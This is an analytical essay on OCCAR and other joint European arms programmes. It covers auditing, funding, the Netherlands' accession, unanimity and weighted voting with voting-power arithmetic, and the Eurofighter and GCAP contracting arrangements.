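Two kinds of auditors check OCCAR from outside the Executive Administration. One is the Board of Auditors, to which each member appoints one representative. It examines the annual accounts and reports to the Board of Supervisors. According to the Dutch answers to the Tweede Kamer, it works independently and also checks whether OCCAR uses its resources economically and effectively and whether its internal controls are adequate. This remit is wider than that of the NATO auditors of NETMA's accounts, who give no opinion on how effective the controls are.

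Article 44 gives national auditors their own right to obtain all the information and examine all the documents that OCCAR's staff hold on programmes in which their country takes part, and on the running of the Central Office. This access is meant to let them report to their own parliaments, which therefore do not have to rely on what OCCAR chooses to publish.

Article 45 requires the national auditors to consult each other and the Director before they use this right, except in exceptional circumstances. Dutch members of parliament asked whether this requirement restricts the auditors' independence. The government replied that it was meant to avoid unnecessary interruptions and protect other members' information, which does not quite answer the question. The article requires consultation, not consent, so the Director has no veto, but the staff get advance notice of what the auditors want to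 see.

A more important restriction is that Article 44 gives national auditors a right to see the files only of programmes their own country takes part in. To compare OCCAR's performance across all its programmes, auditors from several countries would have to work together, or the Board of Supervisors would have to order an audit under Article 47.

### Money and consent

OCCAR has no investment budget of its own, so its staff cannot start a programme just because they think Europe needs one. Its annual budget has an administrative section for running the organisation and an operational section for the programmes. The staff draft both sections, the Board approves them, and the states provide the money. If development goes badly or production costs more than expected, the participating states in principle bear the cost.

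Under Article 33, prototypes, tooling and test equipment acquired with programme money belong to the states that funded them, for their common use. OCCAR itself owns little beyond what it needs for its offices.

Members do not have to join any particular programme, but Article 6 requires each member to prefer equipment it helped to develop within OCCAR. This could discourage a government from paying for a design and then buying a competing foreign product. The Dutch government reads the article as creating no duty to join a programme.

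A member can leave OCCAR by giving six months' notice after consulting the others, but it must meet its obligations until it leaves, and commitments that are still running continue after it leaves. If a member fails to meet its obligations, the others can expel it by unanimous decision. Expulsion would be hard to use against a large customer because it would not replace the lost money if, for example, Germany stopped paying for a programme.

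### OCCAR's work in 2026

OCCAR is managing 24 development or procurement projects, according to the Dutch memorandum. An undated OCCAR vacancy notice gives a figure of about 32 programmes, so the total seems to depend on the date and method of counting. Besides the A400M, the Boxer and the French and Italian ships, the projects include radios, radars, torpedoes, missiles and software.

The Dutch government sees hardly any overlap between OCCAR and NSPA, because NSPA mainly handles logistics and maintenance while OCCAR specialises in developing and building complex weapons. When the two worked on a shared fleet of tanker and transport aircraft, OCCAR bought the aircraft and then handed the project to NSPA, which manages the fleet.

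Seven of the 24 projects receive EU money. OCCAR's work with EU money began with a radio project called ESSOR and a large European drone. The participating states were already paying their share of both through OCCAR contracts, and the European Commission (2020) decided to let OCCAR manage the EU grants as well. The Commission expected to give up to €100 million to the drone and €37 million to the radio. This arrangement let the companies deal with a single manager for both sources of money.

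In November 2024, the European Commission signed a framework agreement with OCCAR that is meant to simplify the transfer of further projects (European Commission 2024). It had already entrusted six major projects to the organisation. EU money can cover more than half of a project's cost. The European Defence Fund provides €65 million of the €101 million budget for the naval project for sharing sensor data, and eight countries pay the rest. For HYDIS, a study of how to shoot down hypersonic missiles, the fund provides €80 million and four countries about €60 million.

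OCCAR's staff have less to decide on these projects because the Commission sets the budget and selects the group of companies and research institutes before OCCAR starts managing the project. The Dutch government nevertheless expects no closer institutional tie between OCCAR and the Commission. OCCAR's members, including the United Kingdom, still decide which projects it accepts.

The EU has also created a legal form for joint programmes, the Structure for European Armament Programme (SEAP), which the Commission proposed in March 2024 as part of the European Defence Industry Programme. Governments that set up a SEAP get a separate legal body and standard procedures, and they can qualify for more EU funding and for an exemption from value-added tax on equipment they own jointly. OCCAR already has a legal identity, procedures and experienced staff, while the members of a new SEAP would have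 to find staff. A SEAP may therefore appeal most to governments that want the financial advantages and are willing to build an organisation around one programme, much as the Eurofighter states did.

### The Netherlands joins

The Netherlands is due to become OCCAR's seventh member on 1 January 2027. Großwald's *Netherlands to join OCCAR as seventh member state* (2026) reported in October that both chambers of the Dutch parliament had approved accession. The country had put accession on hold in 2002 because members of parliament doubted that it would benefit Dutch industry.

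Membership will cost the Netherlands about €1.5 million a year net. Each member's share of OCCAR's general running costs depends on its number of votes. The Netherlands will no longer make the per-project contributions to those costs that partners pay, but it will still pay separately for the programmes it joins. The government told parliament that the fee could rise if OCCAR takes on more projects and needs more staff, which the Board would have to decide.

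For this money, the Netherlands expects to hear about new projects earlier, while it can still influence the design. Its companies will also be able to compete for work on projects in which the Dutch government does not take part. The government hopes to save its purchasing staff some work, although it will have to send people to OCCAR's committees and divisions and keep a few at home to follow progress. When asked for measurable goals, it named none, but it offered to discuss the results with parliament after perhaps five years.

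OCCAR's rules now require a non-member to conclude a legally binding international agreement for each new project, a recent change that makes it less convenient to remain a partner. Under Dutch practice this agreement would be a treaty, which takes a relatively long time to conclude and would still give the Netherlands no say in OCCAR's own decisions. For a country that expects to join several projects, acceding once to the Convention is simpler. Other regular partners could join OCCAR for the same reason, while a country that wants only one weapon may decide that a single agreement is enough.

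## Unanimity: what one state's veto does to a joint programme

Each state in NETMA has one vote and decisions must be unanimous, so Spain, the smallest buyer of the Eurofighter, has as much power to block a proposal as Britain, the largest. Britain agreed to buy 232 of the 620 aircraft originally planned, or 37 per cent, according to the National Audit Office's *Management of the Typhoon Project* (2011).

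The main argument for unanimity is that no state has to pay for a weapon it did not agree to, or depend on one that its partners have changed against its will. In 2004, for example, Britain decided to retire its Jaguar attack aircraft and use Eurofighter for ground attack instead. If a majority could have dropped that role from the joint design, Britain might have had no suitable aircraft for it. Britain could use its veto to prevent that, but not to make its partners, who were in less of a hurry, pay for new weapons sooner.

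### What it costs to agree and what it costs to lose

The standard economic analysis of voting rules is Buchanan and Tullock's *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (1962), which compares two costs that a member of a group can expect. The first is the harm from decisions against the member's interests. It falls as more members have to agree, and reaches zero under unanimity because nobody willingly accepts a loss they can prevent. The second is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises with the number who must agree, steeply so near unanimity. The best rule requires agreement from the number of members that minimises the sum of the two costs. *The Rule of Unanimity*, also by Buchanan and Tullock, concludes that a rational person would always choose unanimity if reaching decisions took no time or effort.

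The second cost rises so steeply because under unanimity the others cannot replace a member who asks for too much. Suppose an upgrade would bring each of four states €100 million more than it costs them. One refuses to agree unless the others give it a further €150 million in work or money. The other three would still gain €150 million between them if they accepted, so the demand may succeed. If three votes were enough, they could reject the demand and go ahead with the upgrade. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter by Buchanan and Tullock, adds that people make concessions less readily in larger groups, where agreement depends less on any one of them.

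Buchanan and Tullock expect members to insist on near-unanimity for decisions that could severely damage one of them, and to accept less for more ordinary business. A fighter programme involves both kinds of decision. Starting production commits a government to billions, while changing a maintenance manual commits it to very little, so the theory gives no reason to require four signatures for both.

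Buchanan and Tullock assume for simplicity that members must stay, so their theory fits less well when members can leave. A state that would lose little by leaving has less need of a veto, because it can leave rather than accept a decision that would hurt it more. It also has less power to hold out, since its partners may prefer to continue without it. In a weapons programme, a state loses little by leaving while the partners are still studying designs. It loses much more once it has paid for development and retired the aircraft that the new one was meant to replace, so the theory describes the later years of a programme better than the early ones.

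### The joint-decision trap

Unanimity can also keep a bad arrangement going. In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, Scharpf (1988) compared the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, with programmes that Germany's federal government ran jointly with its states (*Länder*). In both cases the member governments made the central decisions themselves and had to agree unanimously or nearly so.

One of the German programmes subsidised industry in poor regions. After 1974, recession hit older industrial regions that had been too prosperous to qualify. The governments could not agree to move money to the older industrial regions from those already receiving it, so the federal government paid for additional programmes and the old subsidies continued.

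Scharpf's explanation depends on what happens if the governments fail to agree, which he calls the "default condition". When they set up a joint scheme, failure to agree leaves each of them free to act alone, so nobody joins without expecting to benefit. Once the scheme is running, failure to agree leaves the existing policy in place, so a single government that likes that policy can block any change. The others may be unhappy with the results and still prefer the scheme to breaking it up or handing power to a central authority.

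A member that benefits from OCCAR's voting rules can also veto changes to them. Members can revise the treaty's voting annex only by a unanimous decision of ministers, according to the text in the Dutch Treaty Database.

Scharpf excludes associations that members can leave very easily, so his argument, too, applies mainly to programmes that are well under way. Even then, whether it applies depends on what the states are deciding. If they fail to agree on an upgrade, they keep the old aircraft, and if they fail to agree on a new division of work, the old one normally continues until the agreement runs out. Those cases look like the trap he describes. But if they fail to agree on starting production, they get no aircraft, which puts pressure on all of them to agree.

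What happens when the states disagree is especially important for exports. A British minister told Parliament in 1994 that companies had to inform the Eurofighter states before selling the aircraft to other countries, and that the states could forbid a sale or attach conditions (Hansard, 1994). If one objection is enough to forbid a sale, every state has a veto over exports, but if a ban requires unanimity, any one state can block the ban.

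The UK government's *Convention on the Establishment of the GCAP International Government Organisation* (2023) requires a programme to be approved in phases. This prevents old terms from continuing indefinitely, but it also gives each state another chance to refuse at every new phase.

The Eurofighter states have also agreed unanimously to some reforms. By 2011, for example, they had agreed to cut their joint support and upgrade contracts from 12 to four. This suggests that requiring unanimity makes change slow and expensive but not impossible.

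### Waiting for the last state

As a hypothetical example, suppose four states must all approve a proposal. Each takes three months on average, independently of the others, and its chance of approving in the next week is the same however long it has already taken (an exponential distribution). The first approval arrives after 0.75 months on average, because it can come from any of the four. The second takes another month, the third another 1.5 months and the last another three. Unanimous approval therefore takes 6.25 months on average, almost half of it waiting for the last state.

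Suppose each state has a 95 per cent chance of approving at all, independently of the others. The chance that all four approve is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. With seven states it is about 70 per cent.

| Who has to approve | Average wait if every state eventually approves | Chance of approval if each state has a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One state | 3 months | 95% |
| All of three | 5.5 months | 86% |
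| All of four | 6.25 months | 81% |
| Any three of four | 3.25 months | 99% |
| All of seven | 7.8 months | 70% |

The same calculation applies to deadlines. The Eurofighter states have a suggested limit of 40 working days for a decision, and the National Audit Office reported that they can find it hard to meet. If each state met it 95 per cent of the time, all four would meet it only 81 per cent of the time.

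Real approvals are not independent, because the same recession or military threat can influence every government at once. If all four always decided alike and at the same moment, the wait would fall to three months and the chance of approval would rise to 95 per cent. If no two states ever refused the same proposal, the chance would be 80 per cent, so assuming independence gives nearly the lowest possible chance of approval.

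The delay can be longer, because governments sometimes wait for each other. In the illustration, if one state starts its three months only after another has finished, the average wait for all four rises to 7.3 months, and if all four decide in turn, it is 12 months. In 1997, Italy would not commit itself to Eurofighter production until Germany had done so. Jeziorski reported in Flight International that the German parliament approved the start of production in its defence budget vote on 26 November and that Italian parliamentary committees followed on 9 December. The ministers were then due to sign on 22 December. Italy needed only 13 days after the German vote, presumably because officials had prepared the decision while they waited.

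Parliamentary calendars make the wait less regular than the illustration assumes. A proposal ready a month before the annual budget vote may wait only a month, while one ready a month after it may wait eleven, unless the government can find money elsewhere. A programme with four governments on different calendars has four such dates to meet, and an election can disrupt any of them.

States sometimes sign a joint agreement before every partner is ready. On 16 May 1988, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom signed the agreement to develop Eurofighter while Spain was still completing its national procedures, according to Hansard (1988). Signing early saves time when the last approval is a formality, but is risky when the last government has real doubts.

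### Ways round a veto

Governments can overcome a veto with a package deal, which combines several decisions so that each government gains overall, even if it dislikes some of them. Scharpf describes how Germany accepted the European Community's expensive farm policy in exchange for a common market for its industrial exports. Such deals are harder to reach when a government fears losing something money cannot replace, such as control over its own forces, or when nobody knows how large the loss will be. In a weapons programme, a deal can also make the weapon more complicated if each state accepts the others' preferred equipment in return for its own.

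Governments can also compromise on quantity. In July 2009, the Eurofighter states signed a contract for another 112 aircraft after months of debate about the cost, according to World Politics Review's *Eurofighter Program Saved by Compromise Deal*. That brought their orders to 472, which left 148 of the planned 620 without a contract.

Under a silence procedure, which NATO's council uses for NETMA's audits, a proposal passes unless a state objects by the deadline. The allies had three days to object to the paper that accompanied NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2023 Financial Statements* (2024). Every ally kept its veto, but none could delay the paper just by failing to answer. The procedure is useful for routine business, but it is of little use when a government is opposed, and few governments would want to commit billions by staying silent.

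The states can also agree once to delegate a whole class of decisions. Buchanan and Tullock observe that giving one person the power to decide removes the need to bargain, but exposes everyone else to decisions they may dislike. A spending limit restricts that exposure. If the states let a manager approve changes of up to €1 million each and €20 million a year in total, no state can lose more than its share of €20 million a year on changes it did not vote on individually.

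Safety decisions are suitable for delegation if the states can first agree on common standards. The 2016 Eurofighter certification agreement did this. It replaced a process that, according to ADS, had required a four-nation agreement.

A state that cannot persuade its partners may pay for a national variant. Britain did this when it wanted its early Eurofighters to take over from the Jaguar. It first asked industry for the upgrade in June 2004, and the RAF declared it ready for combat in July 2008. A larger upgrade that all four states had to approve was expected to take about seven years. Britain paid the full £119 million for its version. National variants also make it harder to share spare parts and later upgrades, which weakens one of the reasons for buying a joint aircraft.

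Smaller groups have fewer vetoes, which is one advantage of OCCAR's rule that only a programme's participants vote on it. But a government that leaves the group usually withdraws its funding. If four states share the €30 billion cost of developing a fighter and each buys 100 aircraft, losing one partner raises the development cost per aircraft from €75 million to €100 million.

States can divide a large decision into smaller ones instead. Buchanan and Tullock argue that people have less reason to bargain hard when less is at stake in each exchange. By 2011, the Eurofighter states were planning upgrades in smaller steps. However, a state may agree to the first few steps and then refuse a later one on which their value depends.

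### Why a majority cannot release another country's money

States can choose between two designs by majority vote, but the vote cannot force a parliament to fund the chosen one. If three Eurofighter states voted to start production and the fourth objected, the fourth government would still have to put its share into a national budget, and its parliament could refuse. The programme agreements usually do not bind the states in law, and even a binding treaty with penalties would only make refusal more expensive.

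The states ran into this limit in the mid-1990s. They had decided in 1992 to slow Eurofighter's development and production, and they needed a new memorandum to put the changes into effect. Barrie and Jeziorski reported that German objections to the cost had prevented the states from signing it on 19 May as planned. Under a majority rule, Britain, Italy and Spain could have adopted the memorandum without Germany, but they would not have had the German money it relied on.

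Under a majority rule, the other three states could have covered Germany's share, reduced the programme or waited, which were the same choices they had under unanimity. A majority rule therefore changes less than it seems to when a decision needs new money. It mainly makes it easier for the willing states to continue as a smaller group. Likewise, Italy and Japan could not have used a vote to obtain Britain's late contribution to GCAP in 2026.

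Majority voting should help more when the money is already available. The states could use it to choose between two test schedules, approve a change that fits within the budget, or appoint an official. An outvoted government may dislike these decisions, but it does not have to go back to its parliament for more money.

### Leaving as a threat

Withdrawal terms affect bargaining even if no state leaves, because they determine how believable a threat to leave is. Suppose a state still has to pay €3 billion for aircraft it now values at only €2.5 billion. It would lose €0.5 billion by staying, so it will stay if the penalty for leaving is €1 billion. If the penalty is €0.2 billion, it will leave unless the others offer it concessions worth at least €0.3 billion.

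High withdrawal penalties protect the other states from a partner that threatens to leave. They also keep an unhappy partner inside the programme, where it still has a veto, and make it expensive for the others to leave and start again without it. This is close to the situation Scharpf describes. He also notes that a threat to leave is less credible from a country known to have a lot to lose.

Germany tried to get out of Eurofighter production in 1992. The British government said its first priority was to consider the consequences with Spain and Italy, and that it would examine all the alternatives before making a final decision on production (Hansard 1992). Germany stayed, and the four states made the programme cheaper and slower. Jeziorski later reported that they had signed a "long-overdue" development contract formalising the changes. Germany's threat to leave probably helped bring about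 these changes, although all four governments were trying to save money after the Cold War.

Penalties may explain why Germany did not withdraw. A Wikipedia text reposted by The Great Canadian Model Builders Web Page (2013) attributes the decision to stay to the money already spent, the jobs at stake and a "punitive penalty system" that earlier German ministers had accepted. This is weak evidence for the exact terms, but it fits the outcome, since Germany stayed in the programme and got it changed.

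A state can also withdraw in part by buying fewer aircraft. When the four governments signed the production agreements in December 1997, Britain expected to pay about £11.5 billion for production and initial support (Hansard (1998)). The agreements capped what each state could have to pay. The British official in charge of the project argued that Britain would meet its commitment by buying 40 aircraft in the third batch (FlightGlobal). That brought its total to 160, compared with the 232 on which its share of the work was based. Because of the cap, Britain's partners could not count on the full order.

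When a state withdraws from OCCAR, Article 56 of the treaty requires the member states to assess what it still owes. They must decide unanimously unless the treaty provides otherwise. Article 57 bars a state from voting on its own expulsion, but Article 56 does not bar a state that leaves voluntarily from voting on what it owes. On a plain reading, the departing state could therefore veto the assessment, and the others might have to go to arbitration.

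## Weighted voting: OCCAR's rule and its arithmetic

OCCAR's members, like NETMA's, decide most matters unanimously. Article 18 of the OCCAR Convention makes unanimity the default, and Annex IV lists the few matters on which members can outvote one another. Most of these require a reinforced qualified majority, under which each state has a fixed number of votes and a proposal fails if ten votes oppose it.

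The list covers the running of OCCAR itself. In a weapons programme the participants set their own voting rule. The weights in Annex IV apply only if the participants adopt them, and they would often have good reason not to. Germany has ten votes and the Netherlands will have five, so if the two had copied OCCAR's rule for the Boxer, only Germany could have blocked a proposal.

### What the members can decide by weighted vote

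The founders put a first list in the 1998 Convention, which the Foreign and Commonwealth Office printed in its Treaty Series in 2007. The Board of Supervisors agreed on a longer list in Rome on 10 June 2014. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office says the longer list came into force on 15 March 2017.

| Decision | 1998 annex | Since March 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting a new member | Weighted vote | Weighted vote |
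| OCCAR's rules and regulations | Weighted vote | Weighted vote |
| Organisation of the Executive Administration | Weighted vote | Weighted vote |
| Appointing the Director | Weighted vote | Weighted vote |
| Appointing the Deputy Director | Unanimity | Weighted vote |
| Assigning a programme to OCCAR, or bringing in an existing one | Unanimity | Weighted vote |
| Agreements with outside states and organisations | Unanimity | Weighted vote |
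| Creating or dissolving committees | Majority of the votes | Majority of the votes |
| Anything not on the list | Unanimity | Unanimity |

The change to the rule for assigning programmes to OCCAR is probably the most important. Before 2017, Belgium could have stopped OCCAR from taking on a warship for France and Italy, even though it would not have paid for the ship or voted on it afterwards. Belgium and Spain would now each need an ally to block a programme. France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom can still do so alone, because each has the ten votes required.

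Spain and Belgium therefore agreed to an amendment that removed only their own vetoes. They may have expected never to use them, or may have cared more about letting OCCAR take on work quickly. The amendment entered into force 33 months after the decision in Rome. Every member first had to notify the French government, which keeps the treaty, that it accepted the change, and this took most of that time.

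The new annex also dropped a clause that let members re-examine the voting system after three years. The Dutch government's memorandum to the Tweede Kamer describes this clause as an addition, but the clause appears in the 1998 text and not in the current one.

Unanimity still applies to the annual budgets and the appointment of auditors, since neither is on the list. The members can appoint the Director and the deputy by weighted vote, but under Article 16 the Board also appoints "other senior" staff, whom the annex does not mention. On a plain reading, one state could therefore veto the choice of a division head but not of the Director.

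Under another provision of the annex, members who disagree about which voting rule applies must decide unanimously, which could help a state about to lose a vote. Suppose Spain opposes a reorganisation of the staff that everyone else supports. It could argue that the plan is really a budget decision, which is not on the list. If the others accept that the dispute is genuine, Spain regains its veto. They could instead call the dispute a pretext and ask for arbitration, but the tribunal has six months to rule and can take up to five more, so for most proposals it would be quicker to offer Spain a concession.

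### Ten votes out of 53

France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom have ten votes each, Spain has eight and Belgium has five, for a total of 53. The Netherlands will add five when it joins on 1 January 2027, raising the total to 58.

Members of the Dutch Tweede Kamer asked whether five votes suited their country's contribution and ambitions. The government answered that it was content, because each country's votes broadly match the size of its defence industry. It added that the founders gave themselves ten votes each, and that the existing members decide how many are appropriate for each newcomer.

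The vote numbers may also have been modelled on those in the European Community's Council. After Spain joined the Community in 1986, these seven countries had the same numbers of votes there: ten for each of the four largest, eight for Spain, and five each for Belgium and the Netherlands. But a single country could not block a Council proposal that required a qualified majority. Such a proposal needed 54 of the 76 votes, so stopping it took 23 votes, and therefore at least three countries. In OCCAR, Italy can stop a proposal alone with its ten votes.

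The two rules also treat abstention differently. The Community counted votes in favour, so a country that abstained under the qualified majority made a proposal harder to pass. OCCAR's annex counts only votes against and sets no minimum number in favour. Germany can therefore abstain and let a proposal through, which may suit a minister who does not want to defend the decision at home. According to Impactpool, the Board's procedures are in a separate OCCAR rulebook, OMP 3, which could set a quorum.

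OCCAR has also kept its blocking threshold at ten votes while the total number of votes has grown. Ten votes were a quarter of the total when the four founders were the only members. They are now 19 per cent, and will be 17 per cent once the Netherlands joins. If OCCAR keeps admitting countries with five votes each, any two of them will be able to block a proposal, so each new member brings the weighted rule slightly closer to unanimity.

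### How much power the votes give

A state's share of the votes is a poor guide to its influence, because votes matter only if they can change a result. The Banzhaf index measures that influence by considering every way the members could divide into supporters and opponents. In each division where the proposal passes, a supporter's vote is decisive if the proposal would fail were that supporter to switch sides. A state's index is its share of all decisive votes.

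Six members can divide in 64 ways. A proposal passes in only three of them, because all four founders must support it and at least one of Spain and Belgium must as well:

- All six support it. Any founder could defeat it by switching, but Spain or Belgium could not, which gives four decisive votes.
- Only Belgium opposes it. Any founder could defeat it, and so could Spain, since Spain and Belgium have 13 votes together. That gives five decisive votes.
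- Only Spain opposes it. The founders and Belgium are decisive, which again gives five.

Each founder has three of these 14 decisive votes, and Spain and Belgium have one each. Spain has three more weighted votes than Belgium but no more formal power, because neither can block a proposal alone and together they can.

With the Netherlands included, the seven members can divide in 128 ways, and a proposal passes in four of them: when everyone supports it, or when Spain, Belgium or the Netherlands is the only opponent. Only the four founders are decisive when everyone supports the proposal, but all six supporters are decisive when one of the other three members opposes it. That makes 22 decisive votes, four for each founder and two for each of the others.

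| State | Votes | Share of votes, six members | Banzhaf index, six members | Share of votes, seven members | Banzhaf index, seven members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each founder | 10 | 18.9% | 21.4% | 17.2% | 18.2% |
| Spain | 8 | 15.1% | 7.1% | 13.8% | 9.1% |
| Belgium | 5 | 9.4% | 7.1% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| Netherlands | 5 | not a member | not a member | 8.6% | 9.1% |

Belgium's share of the votes falls when the Netherlands joins, but its share of voting power rises. At present, Belgium's vote can help block a proposal only when combined with Spain's, since each founder can block one alone. From January, Belgium will be able to block a proposal with either Spain or the Netherlands.

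The rise is partly a result of measuring power as a share of the total. If every state decided by tossing a coin, Belgium's vote would settle the result one time in 32, both before and after the Dutch accession. Each founder's vote would settle it three times in 32 before the accession and two times in 32 after, so Belgium's share grows because the founders' power shrinks. An alternative measure, the Shapley-Shubik index, is based on states declaring their support one after another in random order. A state's power is the probability that its support completes the majority. On this index, Belgium has a thirtieth of the power now and a twenty-first after the Dutch accession. Spain has the same power as Belgium on both measures.

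Between Belgium's accession in 2003 and Spain's in January 2005, Belgium's votes could not change the outcome of any decision under this rule. The only other members were the founders, each of which could block a proposal alone. Belgium's five votes were too few to block one and made no difference when added to a founder's. Its index was therefore zero, although it had 11 per cent of the votes. It still had a veto wherever the members had to be unanimous, which at that time included the assignment of programmes.

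A newcomer's number of votes can therefore matter to the other members. With four votes instead of five, the Netherlands would have had nine together with Belgium, one too few to block a decision. Spain's index would have been 12 per cent, and those of Belgium and the Netherlands 4 per cent each. Belgium thus gained as much from the fifth Dutch vote as the Netherlands did. The annex lets members admit a country by weighted vote but does not list the decision on how many votes it gets, so that decision probably requires unanimity. In that case, Belgium could have insisted on five.

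The simple majority for creating or dissolving committees produces another odd result. With six members it takes 27 of the 53 votes, so three founders are enough, as are two founders and Spain. Two founders and Belgium have only 25. Belgium's votes never change the outcome, while Spain has as much power as each founder, a fifth of the total. Once the Netherlands joins, a majority will take 30 votes, and two founders will need either a third founder or any two of the three non-founders. Belgium will then have the same power as Spain. These committees could be important. In a declaration of February 2000, which the Dutch government's Treaty Database reproduces, France said OCCAR's financial rules should provide for specialised committees, especially on the budget, that could take over some of the Board's powers.

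### What a threshold of eleven would change

Raising the threshold from ten opposing votes to eleven would end every single-state veto over the matters on the list, because no member has more than ten votes. Any two of the six members could still block a proposal, since even Spain and Belgium have 13 votes between them. All six would therefore have equal power, a sixth each, despite their different numbers of votes.

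With seven members, the result is slightly less equal. Belgium and the Netherlands have exactly ten votes together, so they could no longer block a proposal as a pair, while every other pair could. Spain would have the same index as Germany and the other founders, 7/45 or 15.6 per cent, and Belgium and the Netherlands would each have 5/45, or 11.1 per cent.

The Banzhaf index treats all divisions as equally likely, which is unrealistic for proposals that officials have spent months negotiating. If each state instead has a 95 per cent chance of supporting a proposal, independently of the others, the chances of passing are:

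| Rule | Six members | Seven members |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 74% | 70% |
| Ten opposing votes defeat a proposal | 81% | 81% |
| Eleven opposing votes defeat a proposal | 97% | 96% |

OCCAR's rule removes most of the risk that Spain, Belgium or the Netherlands will block a proposal, but most of the remaining risk comes from the founders' vetoes. Raising the blocking threshold by one vote would do more to help proposals pass than the current weights do. As with unanimity, assuming that governments object independently overstates the benefit of the reform, because they often object for the same reasons, and a proposal that two of them dislike would fail under either threshold.

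Any founder could refuse this change, since amending the annex requires unanimity. A founder outvoted on assigning a programme would not have to join or pay for it, although OCCAR might need more staff and a larger general budget. It would have more reason to refuse the change for votes on the purchasing rules, because these apply to every programme it joins. The members could therefore adopt the higher threshold for assigning programmes and keep the present one for OCCAR's rules.

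It is harder to tell which voting rule covers agreements with outside bodies, but OCCAR's 2024 framework agreement with the European Commission presumably fell under the weighted rule. If so, Britain, which has left the EU, could have blocked it alone, while Spain could not. If the threshold had been eleven, the five EU members could have approved it over a British objection. Britain might then have preferred to leave an organisation that was working more closely with the EU against its wishes.

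### What the votes cost

Members with more votes pay more towards OCCAR's general running costs, but the Convention contains no formula for this. Article 34 says only that the members bear the costs and that detailed rules will settle their contributions.

The Netherlands will pay €1.5 million a year, or €300,000 per vote. If contributions are strictly proportional to votes, each founder would pay €3 million, Spain €2.4 million and Belgium €1.5 million, for a total of €17.4 million from the seven members. Spain would pay €900,000 a year more than Belgium but have no more power under the reinforced qualified majority. The founders would pay twice as much as the Netherlands and have twice its Banzhaf index, so their contributions would be roughly in proportion to their power.

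These sums are small next to what the states spend on weapons. Spending more on OCCAR programmes gives a country no extra votes on the Board, even in choosing the Director. Within each programme, though, the participants can agree to give more votes to those who pay more.

The link to votes also gives members a reason to care about the financial rules. The Board adopts these rules, and "rules and regulations of OCCAR" are on the list of matters decided by weighted vote. The four founders and two other members could therefore perhaps change how members share the running costs over the seventh's objection. The seventh would still have some protection because it could refuse to approve the annual budget.

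### What the rule does if nobody votes

OCCAR's member states rarely seem to use this arithmetic openly, because they try to agree without voting. When Dutch MPs in the Tweede Kamer asked how the ten-vote threshold fits with the principle of unanimity, the government replied that OCCAR's members always seek unanimity and listed the decisions to which the threshold applies. It gave no example of a state being outvoted.

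A voting rule can affect even a negotiation that ends in agreement, because the members know what would happen if talks failed. Suppose new purchasing rules would save five of the six members €2 million each and cost Spain €1 million. Under unanimity, Spain could hold out for a large part of the others' €10 million. Under weighted voting, the other five could adopt the rules without Spain's consent. They might still offer Spain €1 million to cover its loss and keep its goodwill, but they would have little reason to offer €8 million. Spain could ask Belgium to join it in opposition, but Belgium would want at least €2 million to replace its lost saving, which is more than Spain would lose if the rules passed.

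If Italy were the country that lost €1 million, it could demand as much as it could under unanimity, because it can block the rules alone. In all these cases the members would probably reach an agreement and the minutes would record no opposing votes, but what each state received for its consent would differ.

The members may also have an unwritten rule against outvoting each other, because they need one another's money for later programmes. If such a rule exists, Spain and Belgium still have vetoes in practice, and the weighted rule has very little effect. The Dutch description of constant efforts to agree fits this explanation as well as it fits bargaining under the threat of a vote.

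The 2017 amendment is some evidence that the governments thought the rule mattered, because they negotiated a longer list and then spent almost three years bringing it into force. But they may have wanted the rule only as a fallback for an emergency, such as a new government that refused to cooperate on anything.

Voting rights can also affect which purchasing rules an agency must follow, even when no vote is taken. Heuninckx (2011), in *The Law of Collaborative Defence Procurement Through International Organisations*, argued that bodies like OCCAR must follow the general purchasing principles of the EU treaties unless non-EU states control their decisions. All of OCCAR's members were then in the EU. Under one of the amendments to EU law that Heuninckx proposed, control would depend on whether the representatives of EU states had the votes to take decisions that everyone else on the board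 opposed.

OCCAR's EU members passed that test in 2011 but have failed it since Britain left the EU, because Britain's ten votes are enough to block them. With a threshold of eleven, they would still pass it for the decisions on the list. Failing it would not necessarily free OCCAR from EU law, because the proposed definition also covered bodies financed mostly by EU states, as OCCAR probably is, and because Britain can block decisions but not impose them. The EU members now need British consent to bring OCCAR's purchasing rules closer to EU law.

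## Keeping government oversight separate from the companies that build the weapon

Once the participating states have agreed on what they want, their agency has to buy it from a company at a fair price. To do that, the agency must be able to turn down a price, reject faulty work or insist on another supplier. The governments that direct the agency often make this difficult because they also want the company to do well.

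### From the ministry to the subcontractor

The ministries set the requirement and provide the money. The agency turns the requirement into a contract, and the prime contractor designs the weapon and assembles it with parts from subcontractors. Those parts can make up most of the weapon. Herman Claesen of BAE Systems told the House of Commons Defence Committee (*Oral evidence*, 24 January 2024) that at least half of the GCAP fighter, and probably closer to 60 per cent, would come from suppliers.

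The agency contracts only with the prime contractor. If a radar is late, the agency complains to the prime contractor, which complains to the radar's maker. The agency cannot instruct the radar's maker or inspect its accounts unless the main contract requires the prime contractor to include those rights in its subcontracts.

GCAP's joint organisation is called GIGO, short for GCAP International Government Organisation. The staff who place its contracts form the GCAP Agency.

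| Question | Eurofighter | OCCAR programmes | GCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the requirement? | The four states | The participating states, in consultation with OCCAR | The three states |
| Who signs the main contract? | NETMA and Eurofighter GmbH | OCCAR and a prime contractor, such as Airbus or ARTEC | The GCAP Agency and Edgewing |
| Who checks the company's costs? | National price investigators | National authorities, when OCCAR asks them | The treaty does not specify |
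| Who certifies the product? | National authorities, with some of the work done by Eurofighter GmbH | Mainly national authorities | National authorities, with the agency coordinating |

The contract determines who pays if the work costs more than agreed. Suppose the agency and the company agree on €1 billion and the work costs €1.2 billion. Under a fixed price, the company pays the extra €200 million. If the contract reimburses costs, the states pay it, and if the contract splits overruns equally, each side pays half. A joint company with few assets cannot absorb a large loss, so a fixed price protects the states only if the company's owners guarantee its debts.

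### Eurofighter GmbH and its four governments

Airbus, BAE Systems and Leonardo own Eurofighter GmbH, the company that contracts with NETMA. Airbus has separate German and Spanish partner companies in the programme, so each of the four governments on NETMA's board has a national company on the other side of the negotiation. According to Eurofighter, the current support contract follows the same national pattern, ends on 31 December 2026 and has options worth €0.9 billion on top of its basic value.

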